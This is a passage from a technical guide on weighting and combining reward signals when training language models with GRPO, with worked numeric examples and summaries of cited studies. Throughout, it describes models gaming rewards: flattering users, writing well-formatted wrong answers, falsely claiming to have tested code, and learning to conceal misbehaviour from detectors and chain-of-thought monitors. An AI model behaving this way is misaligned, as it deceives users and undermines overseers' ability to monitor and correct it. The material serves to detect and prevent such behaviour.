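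Dividing by the group's spread also affects noise. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the spread falls to a tenth, this minimum rises a hundredfold.

But leaving out the division also has risks. When Liu and colleagues left it out in the tool-use task, accuracy was similar to GRPO's, but none of the outputs had the correct format. The signals' relative influence on each prompt was the same, so the size of the updates probably explains the format failure. In the same kind of training, He and colleagues observed that the correctness score levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and the format score rose only later. The division would have turned the remaining differences in format into full-sized updates, but without it those differences may have been too small to have an effect in the 100 steps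 available.

### Total weight and the KL penalty

In the standard GRPO objective, the KL penalty stands apart from the reward. Leaving out technical details, training maximises

average of (probability ratio × advantage) − β · KL divergence,

where the probability ratio compares the new model's probability of an answer with the old model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. If developers multiply every weight by 10, the differences between rewards and their standard deviation both become 10 times as large, and the advantage doesn't change. As He and colleagues note, only the proportions between the weights matter. How hard training pushes the model then depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps.

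The formula gave advice a lower total weight than code, but GRPO erases this difference by scaling both to the same strength. To restore it, developers can multiply the advantages on advice prompts by about 0.65 after the division. This is the ratio of the two rewards' spreads if the signals are uncorrelated and each is scaled to a spread of 1. Developers could also use a larger β on advice prompts.

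Without the division, total weight does matter. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common at the start, and the reward for a good one is higher by 1. With a penalty strength of 1, the exponential formula gives 73% good answers at the end of training. Doubling all the weights raises this to 88%, and so does halving the penalty. Developers who train without the division can therefore adjust either the total weight or the penalty and keep the other fixed, but they have to report both for others to know how strongly they trained the model.

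Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the strength of the push vary between prompts. For a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of p, the difference between the advantages of a pass and a fail is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With the same β, that is 2 when half the answers pass and about 10 when only 1% do. Davis and Recht show that GRPO therefore maximises approximately the arcsine of √p instead of p. They see no reason to prefer this to the plain pass rate, though they acknowledge that its practical effects are hard to predict with many prompts. If the 1% of passes come from a loophole in the tests, the larger push reinforces the use of that loophole.

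Some methods presented as a better way to balance signals change only the size of the updates. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as giving more weight to signals that vary more, but each signal's spread cancels out of their formula, leaving the plain weighted sum with a different divisor. Hu and colleagues also keep the plain sum and change only the divisor. In their example, one of three signals supplies 91.1% of the reward's variance, and it would still dominate the ranking of answers. Both groups report better results than with GRPO's usual division, by 1.2 and 3.2 points of accuracy in mathematics for one method and 0.8 to 4.2 points in code for the other, so the size of the updates can matter even when the relative weights stay the same.

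Developers have to choose the overall strength of the training signals and their relative weights together. A weaker KL penalty lets the model move further from its starting point, where a learned reward model should usually get a smaller share of the weight. A developer who halves the KL coefficient β to speed up training may also need to reduce the reward model's relative weight.

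## Gates, caps and signals left out of the reward

Even with suitable weights on a common scale, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a loss on a faithful signal with a large gain on one that is easy to game. Suppose the assistant in the running example writes two programs for sorting invoices. The plain program passes every hidden test, and its explanation gets an average score from the reward model. The polished program passes only 90% of the tests, because it drops invoices that have the same date, but its confident explanation scores 2 standard deviations above average. With the earlier weights of 0.77 and 0.18 per standard deviation, and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the tests, the reward is

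R = 2.57·A + 0.18·B,

where A is the share of tests passed and B is the reward model's score in standard deviations above average. (Users' thumbs play no part here.) The plain program earns 2.57 and the polished one 2.67, so training favours the program that loses invoices.

With these weights, an extra 1.4 standard deviations from the reward model raises the total reward as much as passing 10 percentage points more of the tests. Lowering the reward model's weight to 0.12 would rank this pair correctly, but a program that the reward model scored 2.2 standard deviations above average would still beat the plain one.

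*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the same weakness in an agent choosing between finishing a task and keeping a rule. The agent chooses by a logistic function of the weighted scores. If breaking the rule subtracts 5 points and finishing the task adds V, the agent breaks the rule with probability logistic(V − 5), which is 12% for V = 3, 50% for V = 5 and 99% for V = 10. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it.

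### The same two programs under other rules

Developers can combine the signals in ways that limit this trade. The table scores both programs under each rule, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Reward | Plain program | Polished program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.57·A + 0.18·B | 2.57 | 2.67 |
| Gate | 2.57·A, plus 0.18·B only if A = 1 | 2.57 | 2.31 |
| Cap | 2.57·A + 0.18·min(B, 1) | 2.57 | 2.49 |
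| Log-sigmoid transform | 2.57·A + 0.18·log(logistic(B − 1)) | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| Logarithm above a threshold | 2.57·A + 0.18·log(1 + B), for B of at least 0 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Constraint, multiplier at 10 | B + 10·(A − 0.95) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Constraint, multiplier at 30 | B + 30·(A − 0.95) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | the lower of (A − 1)/0.3 and B + 1 | 0 | −0.33 |

Most of these rules rank the plain program first, but they differ in how much a high-scoring explanation can help a program. With the cap, an explanation can gain at most 0.18 over an average one, which is equivalent to passing 7 percentage points more of the tests. The log-sigmoid transform limits the gain to the equivalent of 9 points. The plain logarithm sets no limit, and the polished program would overtake the plain one if its explanation scored 3.2 standard deviations above average.

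### Gates

In a gate, one signal counts only if another reaches a threshold. In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues write this as

gated score = S₁ if S₂ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

In the mathematics experiments, S₁ gave a point for staying within 4,000 tokens and S₂ gave a point for a correct answer. With equal weights and no gate, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one, while adding the gate reduced the short wrong answer's reward to zero. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

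| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Overlong answers on AIME | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Halving the weight on length had changed very little, and the gate had a larger effect. It raised accuracy on AIME with both methods, but with GRPO the average over all five benchmarks stayed the same, and many more answers were too long. Liu and colleagues claim that a gate completely solves the problem of a model pursuing the easier reward first, which is more than their results support.

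Gates have a cost when few answers pass them. If every answer to a prompt fails, the gated signal is zero for all of them and adds nothing to the update. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in 44% of groups of 16 answers. The problem is worse if the gate multiplies the whole reward, as in

R = F·(w₁·S₁ + w₂·S₂),

where F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the tool-use experiments produced the correct format only 4.7% of the time. At that rate, 82% of groups of four answers would earn nothing, however good their content. Developers would first have to teach the model the format from examples, or give partial credit for it.

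A gate also increases the reward for gaming the gating signal. A trick that gets the polished program through its remaining tests adds 0.26 to the reward under the weighted sum but 0.62 under the gate, because passing also earns the credit for the explanation. A gate therefore works best when the gating signal is hard to game and the other quality has little value if the gating signal is low. Hidden tests in an isolated environment are much harder to game than a reward model.

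If the deciding check is a language model, it has to improve along with the model it checks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the developers alternated between improving a model that verifies mathematical proofs and using it to train the model that writes them. They also added a second check on the verifier's criticisms, which greatly reduced the number of nonexistent flaws it reported.

Random test failures can undo a gate's benefits. If each of ten tests fails correct code 1% of the time, a gate that requires passing all ten wrongly withholds the extra credit from about 10% of correct programs. Rerunning failed tests would prevent most of this.

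A gated score that can be negative creates another problem. A program that passes every test but has an explanation 2 standard deviations below average would earn 2.21, less than the 2.31 for the polished program that fails the gate. The model could then earn more by failing a test on purpose. Developers can avoid this by shifting the gated score so that its lowest value is zero.

An absolute rule can also be wrong. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition is useful when a single violation could end a deployment, but that a mistaken prohibition also does harm, and later experience cannot correct it. A gate that rejects a legitimate kind of answer has the same problem.

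### Caps and saturating transforms

A cap is useful for a signal that tracks quality only up to a point. For example, a reward model may reliably score clear explanations above confusing ones but, between two clear explanations, give the higher score to the one with more padding. Above the cap, the trained model earns no extra reward for padding. It also earns none for turning a good explanation into an excellent one, so the cap has to be high enough to reward the improvements that the signal can detect.

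Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smooth alternative. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want training to multiply each answer's old probability by the probability that it is good. By the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty, the reward then has to be the logarithm of that probability (at a penalty strength of 1). For a reward model trained on human comparisons, that gives

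u = log(logistic(r − r_ref)),

where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference answer's.

Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r, so the model still has a full incentive to improve poor answers. Above it, u levels off. If people would prefer one answer to the reference with probability 99% and another with probability 99.9%, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller factor is sensible because a learned reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably.

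The transform also makes adding scores equivalent to multiplying probabilities, because the transformed scores are logarithms. The total therefore represents the probability that an answer is good in every respect. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90% probability of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that has probabilities of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but after the transform, the first answer's combined probability is 1.8 times the second's (0.81 against 0.45).

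They tested this by training a small PaLM 2 model on one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To make the comparison fair, they tried nine weightings of the raw scores and kept the best. The transformed sum did better at every KL divergence from the starting model, judged by how often an answer beat that model's median on both qualities. Close to the starting model there was little reward hacking, so they attribute the advantage there mainly to better balance between the two qualities. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap grew. When they trained on one quality at a time, the transform also made the model less likely to rely on habits such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to consult a professional.

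The test favours the method in two ways. First, beating the median on both qualities is close to what the transform is designed to achieve. Second, the larger model that judged the answers learned from the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it would probably have missed any flattery that the human raters liked. The derivation also assumes that judgments of the two qualities are independent once the answer is fixed. If the same flattery misleads raters about both, the product overstates how good the answer is.

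The choice of reference matters as much as the shape of the curve. When the reference was zero for every prompt, the transform gave worse results than the raw reward, because a score trained on comparisons has no meaningful zero. Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and a standard refusal for harmlessness. When they combined the two signals, the references acted as the weights, because a lower reference makes a signal level off sooner and leaves more of the incentive to the other signal.

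Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics in which each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction. With the settings they chose, a score r becomes

log(1 + r) if r is above 0, and 2·r otherwise.

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both raw totals are 1. If the transform applies only to harmlessness, the totals become −1 and 0.91. In effect, harmlessness has a weight of 2 below the threshold and a steadily shrinking weight above it. The penalty is still finite, so the first answer would have the higher total if its helpfulness score rose above 4.91.

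A judge model compared responses from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained this way with responses from one trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, it preferred the transformed version 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Counting ties as half, the harmlessness figure was 61%, so more than half of those comparisons were ties. Harmlessness improved without an apparent loss of helpfulness. But the plain sum weighted the two scores equally, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving more weight to harmlessness.

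Neither group used GRPO, which can cancel the effect of a saturating transform. Suppose two programs pass every test and their explanations score 4 and 6 standard deviations above average. With a reference value of 1, the log-sigmoid transform shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.04. If these are the only two answers being compared, GRPO then divides by the spread of their rewards, which makes the gap as large as it would have been without the transform. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division or dividing by a fixed number.

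### Constraints and minimum rules

With a constraint, developers state what level one signal must reach and maximise the other. If the tests must have an average pass rate of at least 95%, the reward is

R = B + λ·(A − 0.95),

and after each update, the multiplier λ changes by

change in λ = η·(0.95 − average A),

where η sets the speed and λ never falls below zero. Training favours the polished program as long as λ is below 20. If λ starts at 10, η is 20 and the average pass rate stays at 90%, the multiplier rises by 1 with each update and passes 20 after eleven. (Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers of this kind to keep reward models near their proxy points.)

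This method suits a requirement developers can state in advance, such as a limit on average length. They set a target instead of guessing a weight, but knowing the right target can be just as hard. If the model can't reach the target, λ keeps rising until the other signal has almost no influence on training. And because the constraint applies to the average, the model can meet it by passing every test on most prompts and failing badly on a few. A gate is better when every answer must meet a standard.

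Taking the minimum of several signals rewards an answer only for its weakest quality. This suits qualities that are all essential, such as accuracy and safety in medical advice, but the signals need comparable scales and sensible zero points. In the table, the zero point is a perfect pass rate for the tests and one standard deviation below average for the reward model, and the plain program wins. If zero were instead the average for both signals, with an average pass rate of 70%, the polished program would win with 0.67 to the plain program's 0. The plain program's lower score would then come from the reward model, and further improvements in its code would add no reward.

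A minimum also puts all the pressure on whichever signal is lowest, even if that one is the easiest to game. It is more sensitive to noise than an average. If three equally good signals have independent noise of standard deviation 1, the noise in their minimum has a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for their average.

### Random and secret weights

If a model games the signals with the largest weights, developers might consider choosing the weights at random. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines this idea for employees. An employer wants balanced work on two tasks. Some employees find the first task easier and others the second, and only the employee knows which. If pay rises linearly with performance at rates known in advance, the employer can't get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice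 of contracts. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns more. An employee who dislikes risk then works on both tasks to insure against the result of the toss.

Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort per unit of work, and the coin toss decides which task pays 1 per unit while the other pays nothing. Their equations then give these results:

| Dislike of risk, r | Work on the easier task | Work on the harder task |
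|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

An employee who doesn't mind risk considers only average pay, which is 0.5 for either task, and does the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that whenever the employee isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, some known contract is better for the employer than the random one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, so a model in training resembles the employee in the last row. If developers toss a coin for each prompt to choose between the tests and the reward model, the average update is the same as with a weight of one half on each, but individual updates are noisier. GRPO differs slightly because it divides by the spread, which normalises each signal on its own when the coin selects it. The average update is then the same as with separate normalisation, which may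 improve the balance between signals but doesn't protect against gaming.

Randomness can help when the rule isn't linear. Suppose the gate's threshold is chosen uniformly at random between 80% and 100% of tests. A program that passes 90% then gets the extra credit half the time, and one that passes 95% gets it three-quarters of the time. The average credit rises gradually over that range, so the model has a reason to improve before it passes every test. The developers could get the same effect without randomness by awarding the average credit directly.

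Ederer and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a fixed but non-linear contract could give employees the same incentives as any of their random ones at a lower cost to the employer. They set such contracts aside because people would find them hard to understand, an objection that doesn't apply to a training program. In an earlier version of the paper, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014) also consider an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the results and, to save money, gives the larger weight to whichever result is lower. This is a softer version of the minimum rule, and unlike a coin toss, it would also influence an agent that maximises expected reward.

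Keeping the signal weights secret has similar limits. A model can learn to flatter just because training reinforces flattery, even if it knows nothing about its reward. Secrecy could matter for a model that acts on information about its grader, as the later o3 checkpoint did, but only until training has taught it which behaviour is rewarded.

Random audits are more promising, because an audit changes the expected reward of misbehaving. In the model that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, sound behaviour pays if

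audit probability × (reward for a sound answer − reward for a caught one) > gain from misbehaving.

If a false claim to have tested the code raises the reward by 0.3 and developers audit 10% of answers, the rewards for passing and failing an audit must differ by more than 3 to deter the claim. A larger penalty can in theory make up for rarer audits, but with GRPO it largely can't. If one of 16 otherwise equal answers receives a penalty, its advantage is −3.9 whether the penalty is 3 or 30.

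Agarwal and colleagues train both the main model and a second model that audits it. As the main model behaves better, the auditor finds fewer problems and has less reason to check, so in their basic model no fixed set of rewards keeps the main model honest while the auditor rarely checks. They have a separate program adjust both models' rewards during training. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, this cut hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. On a separate benchmark, it cut them by 32% compared with a fixed pass-or-fail reward.

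### Leaving a signal out of the reward

Developers may deliberately give a signal a weight of zero. Like the trusted check, a signal left out of the reward is under no direct pressure from training, so developers can still use it to judge the model's work.

In the running example, the users' thumbs ratings are a good candidate to leave out of the reward. Removing them lowers the best achievable net gain on code from 86.0% of the ideal to 85.6%. The formula also predicts no flattery aimed at users once the ratings carry no weight, so they would reflect only real work and noise, and the noise averages out over many users. This holds only if the remaining signals don't reward the same flattery. If the reward model does, users' ratings will rise along with the reward and give false reassurance.

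The choice is harder for detectors of bad behaviour. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers contain a false claim to have tested the code, and a detector catches 90% of them, so it flags 9% of answers. After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the detector flags 1%. If it still catches 90% of false claims, the assistant now makes them in about 1.1% of its answers. But the assistant may be making as many as before, in wording that the detector catches only 10% of the time. The flag rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. Brennan and colleagues, discussing earlier experiments, note that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to conceal misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

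The case for training against detectors is that finding bad behaviour does not remove it. If developers have no better signal for false claims and keep the detector out of the reward, training does nothing directly to reduce those claims. Evidence for this side comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who put the auditor's verdicts into the reward and got fewer hallucinations. They also accept part of the opposing argument, because they train the auditor so that the first model can't learn to exploit a fixed one.

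The case for keeping detectors out of the reward is strongest for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It can reveal intentions that the answer doesn't show, and few other signals could replace it. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* states that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that monitors can keep relying on what models write. It also discloses that graders accidentally scored some chains of thought while OpenAI was training models it later released. OpenAI corrected this and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

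That result is reassuring about limited, accidental grading, but it doesn't show that deliberate, sustained grading would be safe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models doesn't appear to make reasoning much harder to monitor. That finding is about reinforcement learning in general, so it too provides little evidence about training that directly rewards clean-looking reasoning.

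Developers can compromise by training against one detector and keeping another out of the reward. The second detector remains informative only if its blind spots differ from the first one's, so two judge models that read the same text are a poor choice. For false claims about testing, a better second detector would be a program that checks the command log for test runs.

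## Checking and revising the weights during training

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Its training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

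Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable user data and later called this the wrong decision.

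OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have together caused the sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, and its account doesn't describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, or whether OpenAI kept them in later training.

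Changes that pass tests separately can still fail together if each reduces the same safety margin. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 point below an honest one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 with one change and by 0.2 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training begins to favour it.

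OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, rely more on hands-on testing and sometimes run a trial with volunteers before launch. These measures apply to finished models, but developers can catch some problems earlier by testing the weights during training.

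### Testing a set of weights

Developers should first test the complete set of signals, then repeat the run once for each signal, with that signal removed or reduced. For three changes, this takes four runs instead of the eight needed to try every combination. In the example above, the flattery would appear in the full run and disappear when any one change was removed.

Changing one weight at a time makes the results easier to interpret. Han and colleagues varied only the weight on hearts and kept those on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, a heart weight of 0.1 raised hearts by 9.7%, about a third of the gain at 0.3, while helpfulness fell only slightly. They considered 0.1 the better balance. But the proportions also matter, and raising the heart weight lowered the other two signals' shares of the total. Helpfulness had 70%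 of the total weight with no heart signal, 64% at a heart weight of 0.1 and 54% at 0.3.

Each run also needs a trusted check outside the reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a partial version of this at Meta, where they trained 15 successive models for social chat. They used one preference model for the main reward and a second, which compared two answers side by side, only for evaluation. They found predictions of users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward and eventually used two of them only to select training examples. After the public launch, they ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, and seven of the eight versions raised engagement.

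However, both preference models learned from the same collection of human comparisons, so they probably miss many of the same problems. A trusted check has to measure the qualities that a model might sacrifice to raise its reward. GPT-4o's A/B tests apparently didn't do this, since they measured engagement, which flattery can also increase.

Developers should also decide before a run which results will end it. OpenAI was already close to a launch when it had to weigh its testers' doubts against encouraging user data. A rule for the running example might stop training if the engineer's average rating is at least two standard errors below an agreed level at two checks in a row. If quality is really at that level, a single check will be this low by chance 2.3% of the time, so stopping after one low result would wrongly end 37% of runs with 20 checks. Requiring two in a row reduces this to about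 1%, but training then continues longer after a real decline. Saving a checkpoint at every check lets developers return to the last good version of the model.

### Warning signs

Some problems appear in the signals or the answers before anyone could notice them in a finished model.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while the trusted check stalls or falls | Over-optimisation of at least one signal | Which signals account for the rise |
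| One signal rises much faster than the others | The signal is easier to raise, or its scale or weight is too large | The signal's spread within prompts, and a short run on it alone |
| A signal agrees less with the trusted check on new answers | Lower faithfulness, or answers that differ less in quality | The slope b as well as the correlation |
| Answers to different prompts grow alike | A habit that the scorer rewards almost everywhere | Openings, repeated phrases and themes |

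Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report the first and last of these signs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories and another to reply as a clinical counsellor, each against a single reward model for 200 steps. The reward-model scores kept rising in both cases, but on outside benchmarks the storyteller reached 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, and the counsellor reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

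Meanwhile, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". An engineer who reads answers one at a time could miss this, because there is nothing wrong with a single reply that starts with "Okay". Counting common openings and phrases across many prompts takes little effort and doesn't require an expert. The repetition also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

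One signal can diverge from the rest within a few training steps. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on mathematics with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length signals together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. An engineer who checks every 50 steps could easily notice such a change too late. Developers can log each signal at every step, which adds almost no overhead, and run an extra trusted check when one diverges from the rest.

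Falling agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a signal has a faithfulness of 1, and its noise and the real quality of answers each have a variance of 1. Its correlation with quality is then 0.71. If training makes the answers more similar and the variance of quality drops to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the signal is as faithful as before and the slope b is still 1. A fall in b is therefore better evidence that the signal itself has deteriorated.

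### A worked revision

Suppose the developers of the running example see the reward rise while the engineer's ratings stall. They sample four new answers to each of 100 prompts, and the engineer rates them all. They find that the faithfulness of signal B, the reward model, has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5. If real quality and B's scatter around the fitted line both have a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, or 0.12 if doubled to allow for differences between prompts. With the larger figure, the fall is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall of 0.2 would have been too small to justify a revision.

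In the formula for the weights, each signal's share is proportional to b/d, where d is m² plus the noise term. For B this is now

0.5 / (0.8² + 0.10) = 0.68,

compared with 1.35 before. B's share of the total weight drops from 18% to 10%.

The developers also repeat the short training run on B alone, starting from the current checkpoint. With a weight of 0.5, B's score rises by 0.845 and real quality by 0.25. Better work explains 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.125 of the rise in the score, which leaves a gap of 0.72, so

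m = √(0.5 · 0.72 / 0.25) = 1.2.

In the original run, B's score had risen by 0.820 and real quality by 0.50. Someone who looked only at B's score would think that B worked as well as before.

| Estimates for B | b/d for B | Share of A, hidden tests | Share of B, reward model | Share of C, users' thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.0, m = 0.8 | 1.35 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| b = 0.5, m = 0.8 | 0.68 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
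| b = 0.5, m = 1.2 | 0.32 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

These shares are for scores on a common scale, so the developers also have to measure the current spread of B's raw scores before they apply the new weight to them.

### When to stop or repair the signal instead

Lowering a signal's weight works well only if other signals can serve the same purpose. The next table shows the net gain as a share of the ideal, calculated by applying the formula to the final estimates, b = 0.5 and m = 1.2. "Repaired" means that B regains its original properties and weight.

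| Type of request | Old weights kept | Weights revised | B repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Advice | 13% | 29% | 61% |

A new weight recovers half of the loss on code, because the tests there provide most of the incentive for real work, but only a third on advice. The revised weights on advice are 0.23 for B and 0.24 for C, so the assistant now learns mainly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers would do better to stop training on advice until they have repaired the reward model. A specific fault, such as test answers that the model can read, also needs repair, because changing the weight can't make a leaked answer informative.

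Repairing a reward model can also fail. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which the worse answer showed a known bad habit to the roughly 30,000 comparisons used to train their counselling reward model. Test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the newly trained counsellor again improved and then got worse, mostly through different bad habits.

Their own method worked better. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge model then checked every answer and subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied. The storytelling model ended training with a score of 60.5 instead of 54.8, and the counselling model with 3.80 instead of 3.37. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the method,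 but the final gap was larger with a different grader, at 4.06 against 3.54.

Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have achieved nearly three-quarters of this improvement without any penalties. Early stopping is therefore a good choice when developers have a reliable trusted check and no quick repair. The penalties cover only habits that appear in at least two of the 16 groups of answers that the large model samples, so they would usually miss a habit that occurs in only 1% of answers. Even with the penalties, scores fell slightly from their peaks of 62.1 and 3.92.

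After a revision or repair, developers also have to choose which checkpoint to resume training from. A lower weight does little to remove a habit that already appears in nearly every answer, so it is usually safer to resume from a checkpoint saved before the habit spread.

### Automatic reweighting

Developers can let a program adjust the weights instead of revising them by hand. Most such programs respond to how quickly the model learns each signal. For example, *JudgePanel* (2026) learns its weights from training progress because the format score stops improving after about 50 steps while other scores keep rising.

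*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. One multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the model reaches a new best trade-off between the signals on a validation set. The relative weights stay the same, and GRPO usually divides by the spread of the rewards, which would cancel the factor. Any improvement from this method under standard GRPO may therefore be due to chance.

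The other method does change the relative weights. For each signal, it calculates the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would raise the signal fastest. Each weight then changes according to

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τ·I),

where τ sets the speed. I is the inner product of the signal's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, so it is large if the signal responds strongly to training or if improving it also improves the others.

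Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with three rule-based signals, for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, their method matched the best accuracy from three sets of fixed weights (83.6%), and the model's answers were clearer and averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. With another training algorithm, their method reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights. With a third, its accuracy was one point below that of the best fixed weights. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight taken from brevity went to accuracy, which was harder to improve.

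Yuan and colleagues' program adjusts the weights using the scores themselves. It gives a signal more weight if its average is below that of the other signals, if its scores vary a lot, or if it has stopped improving. With their method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for equal fixed weights and 55.9% before training. Equal weights were a poor baseline because they made the model worse. Normalising each signal separately, with the weights still equal, already raised accuracy to 52.5%.

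Neither method estimates faithfulness or manipulability, which makes them risky for signals like those in the running example. For the gradient method, suppose that each signal's gradient is b in the direction of real work and m in the direction of its own form of gaming. For users' thumbs, that gives

I = 0.7·(0.8 + 1.0 + 0.7) + 1.2² = 3.19,

compared with 3.14 for the reward model and 2.09 for the tests. For the method of Yuan and colleagues, suppose that the three signals have averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.46, and no recent progress. The table compares the resulting shares. The gradient method starts from equal weights, with values of τ that add up to 0.5 over the run.

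| Signal | Formula for the weights | Gradient method | Method based on low, variable or stagnant scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | 77% | 23% | 5% |
| B, reward model | 18% | 38% | 17% |
| C, users' thumbs | 5% | 39% | 78% |

The gradient method gives more weight to users' thumbs ratings because they respond strongly to flattery. The other method gives them more weight because they are low and noisy, and it reduces the weight on the tests because the assistant already passes most of them. Both methods make sense if every signal is valid and some are harder to improve than others. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't validate the signals. They tried it with a learned reward model, and it raised scores slightly. But they used the same reward model to evaluate the results, so gaming would have looked like improvement.

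In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead fit weights to evidence of real success. They train coding agents on rubric scores for unfinished attempts, so the agents don't have to complete every task. For each task, a strong language model writes the rubric's criteria and suggests weights. A search program then adjusts the weights until the scores of recorded attempts agree as closely as possible with the results of tests on the finished code.

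Fitting on 13,639 pairs of attempts raised agreement on 3,410 held-out pairs from 66.4% to 72.9%. The 72.9% figure is probably too high, because the researchers split the data by pair rather than by attempt, so the same attempt could appear in both sets. On new attempts during training, agreement averaged 60.9% and ranged from 53.9% to 70.1%. The researchers caution against comparing this average directly with the held-out figure, because the new attempts differed from the recorded ones and an attempt that begins well can still fail.

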